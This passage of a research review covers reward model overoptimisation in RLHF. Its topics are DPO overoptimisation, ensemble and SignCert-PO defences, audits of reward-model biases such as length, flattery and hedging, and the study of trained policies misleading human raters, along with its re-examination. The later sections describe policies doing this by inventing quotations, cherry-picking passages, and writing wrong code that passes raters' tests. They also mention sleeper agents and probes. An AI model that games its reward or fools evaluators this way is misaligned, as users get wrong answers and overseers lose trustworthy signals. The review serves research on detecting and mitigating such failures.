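Both defences are hard to tune outside these experiments. An experimenter can choose the stopping point or penalty that gives the highest gold score, but a developer working on a hard-to-grade task has no gold score, and the proxy score does not show when true quality has peaked.

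### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no explicit proxy score to push too high. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. In place of gold scores, they used the models' win rates against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

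As the policy moved further from its starting point, win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the exact form of the curve remains uncertain.

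Part of the explanation is that DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, one for the preferred answer and one for the rejected answer. Each log-ratio compares an answer's current probability with its starting probability. Log-ratios of +1 and −1 therefore give the same loss as −1 and −3. In the second case both answers have become less likely, and the probability they lost must have gone to answers outside the pair, about which the comparison contains no information. Researchers see both probabilities fall in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found that some fall accompanies improvement, and that win rates decline only once the fall passes a certain point.

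With a correction that stops DPO from rewarding length, the curve changed but still rose and then fell, so the policies must also have been exploiting flaws other than the reward for padding.

Using GPT-4 in place of the gold model makes the results harder to compare with those of Gao's study, where the gold model also labelled the training pairs. Because GPT-4 did not label the pairs used here, some of the decline could reflect differences between its judgements and those of whoever supplied the preferences.

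### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same answer. If their errors differ, disagreement among them suggests that the score may be wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

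Suppose all five models score answer A at 1.5, while answer B gets 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean rule selects B, 1.6 to 1.5, because one model mistakenly scored it too high. The two cautious rules select A. B's lowest score is 1, compared with 1.5 for A. B's variance is 1.44, so with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 0.88, while A's stays at 1.5 because its scores don't vary.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among raters. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones, relative to a single reward model. Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to it when labels were noisy. Under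 PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which lowered quality considerably.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. If all five models had scored answer B at 4, the variance of its scores would be zero and every rule would select it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted for this reason. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Even so, the members made similar errors, and the ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

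### Defences that leave the reward model unchanged

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) keep a single frozen reward model instead of training several for an ensemble, and change how the policy uses its scores. Their method builds on GRPO. They argue that the most important factor is whether the reward model places an answer on the correct side of its group's average, since that decides whether training makes the answer more or less likely.

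A reward model's score is a weighted sum of internal features. Let A be an answer's score minus the group average, and D the distance between its features and the group's average features. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε can change A by at most εD, so the smallest change that would reverse the sign of A has length Δ = |A|/D. SignCert-PO multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ.

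With D = 2 and ε = 0.1, an answer with A = 0.5 has Δ = 0.25 and keeps 60 per cent of its effect. An answer with A = 0.1 has Δ = 0.05 and a multiplier of −1, so training pushes it in the opposite direction.

Ono and colleagues compared this with other defences in a gold-model experiment. For the models in the table below, the gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO uses the reward model's training data to estimate where its scores are unreliable. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's answer above a human-written one.

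| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| GRPO variant, no added defence | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

On general instructions, training without an added defence left the policy worse than it started. SignCert-PO came first in two of these three columns, and BSPO scored higher in the other. The ensemble did badly on the smallest model. Ono and colleagues had built it from smaller reward models to keep the total number of parameters comparable, but using larger ones did not help in that setting. For summaries by the smallest model, even stopping the undefended run at its peak would have given a lower gold score than SignCert-PO's final score.

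These results probably overstate how well all the methods would work on a hard-to-grade task, because Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer could not do there. SignCert-PO also relies on the KL penalty. At a penalty of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Δ measures how easily a judgement would flip, not whether it is correct. If the reward model learned a strong preference for confident mistakes, those mistakes would have a large Δ and keep nearly their full effect.

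As the undefended policy moved away from its starting point, the frozen proxy reward model's agreement with the gold model on the policy's own answers fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With SignCert-PO, agreement stayed around 60 per cent.

A frozen evaluator does not always deteriorate like this. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will turn out to be correct, as the only reward for training on mathematics. In the runs that trained normally, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. However, the correctness of a checkable answer is a far better defined target than helpfulness, so this result does not show that optimisation against a fixed model would be stable on a hard-to-grade task.

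### Accuracy as a predictor

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set, which is how often it scores the preferred answer in a pair higher. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well this accuracy predicts how good the resulting policy is. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

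The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that ranking the proxies by accuracy gave the right order. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. On mathematics prompts, the correlation under PPO was only about 0.15.

How well the proxy's accuracy predicted results also depended on the test pairs. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the pairs compared very good answers with middling ones, while for best-of-n, comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so its results depend on whether the proxy ranks high-quality answers correctly. An ordinary test set, drawn from many models, may contain few such answers.

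Later studies with other reward models mostly agree that a reward model's test accuracy is only loosely linked to the results of optimising against it, particularly with reinforcement learning. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, strongly predicted best-of-n results, but training results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual test set explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own test set explained over 60 per cent.

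*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Their accuracy in choosing the right answer only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance. A score that also checked their reasons correlated at 0.95 with performance on one benchmark. Both this paper and the cultural-awareness paper tested measures they introduced, so their high figures need independent confirmation. But ordinary accuracy was a weak predictor across quite different setups.

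An evaluator that scores better on a fixed test set can still be worse to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges did better on fixed test sets, but policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached higher peak quality, as rated by a gold model, in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain the reversal.

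### Errors that the gold model shares with raters

All of these experiments measure quality with another model. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their gold model learned from human comparisons, so any mismatch between what raters chose and what people wanted would be built into it.

For one riddle in the experiment, the proxy picked an answer about potholes from 30,000 samples. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55 and the standard solution, "A sponge", at 0.48. A policy that switched from the standard solution to the pothole answer would therefore have counted as an improvement.

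The gold design therefore measures only the gap between the proxy and the model that stands in for raters. Even that measurement may be too optimistic. The gold model's labels in Gao's study were perfectly consistent, whereas human raters often disagree, and another network's scores may be easier for a proxy to imitate than human judgement. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings.

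Using human data instead of an artificial gold model solves only part of the problem. Lambert describes an experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. But both halves came from the same pool of comparisons, so the second model shares any mistakes that the raters made consistently. As the policy learns to give more answers that raters wrongly approve, the held-out or gold score will rise, and the fitted curve will show this as an improvement.

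## Audits of what raters and reward models reward besides quality

Audits look for mistakes by raters and reward models by checking which features of an answer win comparisons or raise its score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five open reward models. One led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, three were near the top, and the fifth was an older model built on the DeBERTa network. All five had biases involving length, confident wording and agreement with the user.

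### Regression and rewriting

Auditors use two main methods. In the first, they label each answer in an existing preference dataset for features such as length or agreement with the user's stated belief, then fit a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from those features. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of an answer being chosen, with the other labelled features held fixed. A coefficient of 0.4 for agreement would mean that if two answers match in every other labelled feature, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time.

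*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) applied this method to the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. But a regression can adjust only for labelled features, so if answers that agree with the user are also warmer, and nobody labelled warmth, the coefficient for agreement will include some of the effect of warmth.

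The second method changes one feature of an answer and tries to keep the rest fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each result to undo the change, and the study compared the two rewritten versions so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Four reward models, three judges current in early 2025, and three people per pair compared 100 such pairs for each feature. Averaged over the five features, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

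The share of pairs in which a reward model scores the altered answer higher does not measure how many points the alteration adds. If the two answers are otherwise identical, a bonus of 0.01 points puts the altered answer ahead every time. It is better to compare that share with how often people choose the altered answer in the same pairs.

### Length

Length bias used to mean a preference for longer answers, but current reward models can also prefer shorter ones. Fein and colleagues gave each reward model pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one wrong and one correct. The correct answer was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words), and an unbiased model would choose it equally often in both cases. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, and much better when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose the correct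 answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the bias. It compared three datasets with the reward models trained on them. The last column below gives the average correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

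| Dataset | Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The human raters only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. On most training pairs, the models gave the two answers similar scores throughout training. On the few pairs where a model became confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. A weak preference in the data can therefore dominate a reward model that can learn little else from it.

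### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its highest score. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the model favoured the answer that agreed with the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
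| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Each model had already ranked the right answer first, so a correct suggestion should not have changed the ranking. The DeBERTa model failed to favour the right answer in 40 per cent of cases after a correct suggestion, so some of its apparent deference may be instability when the prompt changes. Such instability can't explain the AllenAI model's results, because that model almost always favoured the right answer after a correct suggestion but favoured the wrong answer more often than not after a wrong one.

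Human preference data also slightly favours answers that validate the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets with a grader that takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who compared four datasets and found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers. The 2023 regression on hh-rlhf also found that, other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

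In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people chose the more flattering version about half the time. The judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while the reward models chose it somewhat less often than people did. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of these pairs. This can happen because two evaluators can choose the flattering version at similar rates but in different pairs.

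### How a slight lean towards agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how optimisation affects a bias like this. Suppose a user states a false belief, and one in five of the starting policy's answers endorses it. Raters prefer the endorsing answer to a correction 60 per cent of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it 0.41 points higher. The exact solution for KL-penalised training multiplies the odds of an endorsing answer by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The share of endorsing answers rises from 20 per cent to 27 per cent when β is 1, and to 94 per cent when β is 0.1.

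Scores usually vary within each group of answers. Let m₁ be the starting policy's average of exp(r/β) over endorsing answers, and m₀ the same average over correcting ones. Then

new odds of endorsing = old odds × m₁/m₀

The share of endorsing answers therefore rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀, or equivalently, when endorsement has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting policy's answers. If the starting policy never endorses the belief, the odds of endorsement stay at zero.

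When optimisation is weak, only the difference between the two groups' mean rewards matters, but when it is strong, a few high-scoring answers can determine which group gains share. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95 per cent of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 5 per cent score 2. The endorsing answers have a much lower mean, and their share falls from 20 to 11 per cent with β at 1, but rises from 20 to 65 per cent with β at 0.2.

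Shapira and colleagues also connect the difference in mean reward to raters' preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the difference equals the average log-odds that raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one. This average can be negative even if raters favour endorsement in most pairs, so counting which side wins more pairs can give the wrong sign. For example, if raters choose the endorsing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 5 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.11.

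To see how often real reward models favour endorsing a user's mistake, they added such mistakes to factual questions and had a language model write 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each. The endorsing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then applied best-of-n to answers sampled from an ordinary instruction-tuned policy. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

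The theory does not explain why raters favour answers that agree with the user. They may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the answers, and that using separate raters would weaken it.

### Assertiveness

Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of answers without otherwise changing their content. Adding the phrase to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy in scoring them above wrong ones by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the direct one above the hedged one, although a user would need the opposite.

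They do not treat every preference for directness as a bias. Their proposed ranking puts a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. A reward model that penalises unnecessary hedging can satisfy this ranking if the penalty is smaller than its reward for being correct.

These tests did not include human raters, so they can't show how much of the bias came from people. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that stylistic features such as assertiveness can bias human judgement. The bias could plausibly have come from people, but comparing the size of human raters' bias with the reward models' would require both to score the same answers.

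### Lists, jargon and familiar styles

Bharadwaj and colleagues did make that comparison for formatting. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their reward models' training data, the answer with list-style formatting was preferred in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one answer had it. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the list version 89.5 per cent of the time, and people chose it about as often. The rate is probably higher on the rewritten pairs because a feature has more influence when nothing else distinguishes two answers. The reward models therefore seem to have added little to raters' existing preference for lists.

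In the training sample, answers with jargon won 54.4 per cent of the pairs in which only one answer had it. On rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time for both jargon and vagueness.

Reward models also respond to features that raters may not notice. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing, compared with that of nine others. The correlations between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models' styles. A policy could therefore raise its score by writing more like a particular language model.

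### When a feature is part of helpfulness

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to reward, because a shorter answer can omit necessary information. For example, a recipe without the oven temperature is worse than a complete one. Agreeing with the user is also right when the user is right, and a list may be the clearest way to set out instructions.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define a feature as *spurious* if expected true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other measured features are known. Testing for this requires a measure of true quality, which preference data alone can't supply.

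Fein and colleagues use correctness as the standard for measuring bias, so most of their tests use questions with known answers. They concede that bias is harder to measure in open-ended writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the human majority, which works for open-ended answers but treats people's taste as the standard. If raters favour flattery, a reward model that rewards it equally will look well calibrated. A third option is to ask a judge whether the feature suits the request. Under the audit prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026), agreement, confidence or length is a fault only when it is "present and unwarranted by the user's request". A separate verdict on each feature is more precise than an overall preference, but the judge may share the biases it is supposed to detect.

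Kim and Seo tested the value of length by training policies with simple formulas as rewards and tracking the scores that a 34-billion-parameter gold model gave their outputs. Rewarding length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and lowered it afterwards. The most reliable formula rewarded length only on open-ended questions, and only when the answer was also relevant and not repetitive. On closed questions it rewarded similarity to a reference answer. The gold score kept rising with that formula. Length therefore seems to have helped up to a point and on some questions, though the gold model may itself score longer answers higher.

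### Corrections and their side effects

Developers can try to remove a bias from the data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. Results were better on Stack, where accuracy also fell but a policy trained with the balanced data produced shorter answers, which simulated raters preferred to the ordinary policy's 57 per cent of the time.

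Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the reward models' training data. They rewrote rejected answers to exaggerate one bias and labelled the original preferred answer as better. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery. Before this training, the models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

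Researchers can also correct a bias inside a trained reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, and called the difference a "length direction". Removing that component before scoring reduced length bias both in models that favoured padding and in models that penalised it. The same method worked for hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The method failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong users also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other harm.

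Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing endorsement is β·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the 60:40 example it is 0.41 points, the same as the reward model's unearned bonus. They derived this penalty but did not train a policy with it. Applying it requires a detector that recognises endorsement of false claims, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

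Correcting one bias can make other behaviour worse, even when the correction works. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against the reward model that had led RewardBench 2, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy. One plausible reason is that hedges take up words, so a policy penalised for length drops them. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the correction a success.

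They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can rule out this outcome, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and varies only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction may succeed, shift the bias to another feature or lower true quality. For example, short answers might be mostly correct from one policy and mostly guesses from another. A length penalty favours both kinds, and an auditor cannot tell from other models' answers which kind the policy will produce.

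Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend applying best-of-n or a short training run to the corrected reward model, then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. This test can detect that a bias has shifted to another feature only if someone thought to measure that feature. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

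## Experiments on whether training misleads human raters

Audits can find bias in raters who still catch most wrong answers, so they don't show whether training the policy makes people easier to fool. To test this, researchers need people to grade the policy's answers from before and after training, and an independent record of which answers are right. Most hard-to-grade tasks have no such record, so Wen and colleagues, who proposed the three levels of reward described earlier, chose two tasks that are difficult for a hurried rater to grade but that researchers can check afterwards.

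One task uses QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, which average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct option for each question. Wen and colleagues kept that option and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The other task uses APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

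They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for the questions and Deepseek-Coder for the programs, against three rewards. Two were reward models for the questions. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, using data from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons made on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers.

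For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitates a rater. It gave a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters' verdicts did with each other (0.63) and better than full correctness did (0.49).

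For the main study, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 programmers, who were students of computer science or electronic engineering. They had already dropped 10 candidates from each group for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage available. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody knew which policy had produced an answer or saw the same problem twice.

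### More approval without more correct answers

Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct in steps of 25 percentage points, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The table compares each policy before and after training, on 250 problems from each dataset.

| Setting | Change in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
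| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time.

The false positive rate covers only problems that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong, so the rise can't be explained by the selection effect that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which training removes only the errors that raters notice. The wrong answers themselves must have become more convincing. Each rate is based on roughly a hundred wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference is about seven points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are too large to be sampling noise.

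With the task-specific reward model, raters became worse at recognising good answers as well as more trusting. The changes in the approval and error rates show this. Approving a wrong answer raises both rates, while rejecting a right one raises the error rate and lowers the approval rate. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the rise in wrong approvals would be half the sum of the two changes, and the rise in wrong rejections would be half the difference. For programming, this gives about 14 extra wrong approvals per hundred programs and almost no extra wrong rejections. With the task-specific reward model, it gives about 11 extra wrong approvals and 5 extra wrong rejections.

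Wen and colleagues checked whether the result could be explained by a few gullible raters or by raters putting less effort into the trained policy's answers. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the policy was trained. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. As for effort, readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

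As a control, they also trained policies on the true objective, rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the question-answering task, raters often chose "unsure" for these policies' answers, because training had not rewarded good explanations. The control suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO itself, made answers misleading.

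### How the trained policies got wrong answers past raters

When answering questions, both the starting and the trained policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, and both policies wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds. The trained policy supported this answer with invented quotations, including figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies, and the rater cited these figures as a reason for agreeing.

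The trained policies also cherry-picked real passages and made causal mistakes that were harder to notice. Their arguments were more consistent than those of the starting policy, which in one case revealed the flaw in its argument by first defending option A and then option B.

Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all of the tests that a rater wrote, typically three to five, while wrong programs from the starting policy usually failed the first. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3 per cent, but the rater caught only the starting policy's error. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on tests. These programs also contained fewer of the faults that raters look for first, such as code that reads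 past the end of a list. These differences are consistent with a reward that depended on passing two easy tests and not on readability.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the problem with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues had used a probe on a *sleeper agent*, a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3 per cent at separating flawed programs from sound ones, where guessing would score 50. A more elaborate probe did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained.

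One plausible reason is that a probe can only find what the network represents. A sleeper agent has learned to switch between good and bad code, and a probe can detect that switch. A small model that writes a faulty program may not represent the fault. If so, the failure shows the limits of tests on deliberately corrupted models, but it is weaker evidence about probing a stronger policy that can recognise its answer is wrong.

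### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) present the most serious challenge to the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the study's code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly standard RLHF produces the effect.

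In the question-answering code, the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but never the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right, not whether it was true to the text. The policy saw little of the story either, because the code kept only the first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that about 88 per cent of training examples did not. GPT-4o can err, but it answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly when given the full training stories.

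A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. The published starting policy already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time. With two options per question, such a policy will be right about half the time whatever else it learns, so its correctness should stay roughly flat during training.

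They then repaired this setting by giving the full story to the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read far longer inputs, and rewriting the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52 to 50 per cent. The reward also rose, so in this run training on an imperfect evaluator made the policy better at the task.

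Because the researchers had changed three things at once, they ran an ablation, which undoes one change to isolate its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. The policy learned little, and its accuracy stayed near chance. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, was gone even without the third change.

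Chandna and colleagues attribute the hacking in the original study entirely to the missing information, but their own ablation contradicts this. Going back to the shortened stories did not bring back the hacking, so the model or the prompts must also have made a difference. The missing information does explain why the original policy could not improve, since accuracy reached 72 per cent only with the full stories.

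Their definition of hacking also makes its disappearance less informative than it sounds. Accuracy in the original fell by only about two points and was near chance both before and after. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at 50 per cent, the result does not count as hacking under their definition, even though the arguments may have become more persuasive without becoming truer. Wen and colleagues measured that possibility with human raters, but Chandna and colleagues ran no human study.

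The re-examination covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same faults, since it was also trained without the stories, but they did not rerun it. They found milder problems in the programming setting, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result.

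### The reply and how much of the result survives

A longer version of the re-examination, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who ran the original study. They describe their work as a *model organism*, a system built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study it, and say the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design. They argue that the deception of human raters was still unintended, because nobody prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a hackable reward does not by itself mean that a pipeline intentionally elicits misbehaviour, and they call intentionality "a spectrum".

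They also defend the setup as realistic. Popular reinforcement-learning software commonly cuts long inputs, and although leading laboratories may have the computing power to avoid this, many other companies may not. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and point to earlier debate experiments in which raters could not see the story either.

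The comparison with hurried people is partly reasonable, because a rater with three minutes often can't verify an argument, and a reward model fitted to such verdicts will track correctness only weakly. But the raters in the study could search the text for a quotation, which the reward models could not do. Chandna and colleagues add that raters in the earlier debate experiments had other help, including a tool that marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. Such a tool would have exposed the invented quotations, though not the selective ones.

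The example of the hurried rater does not explain why the policy itself saw so little of the story. The term "model organism" does not fit the 2024 paper either, because the paper contrasts its own "standard, innocuous practices" with experiments that induce bad behaviour on purpose. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these limits on the models' inputs, which is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

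The control run on the true objective also complicates the criticism. If it used the same cut stories, the policy still learned something about which answers were right, perhaps from the wording of the options, and so knew more than the figure of 88 per cent suggests.

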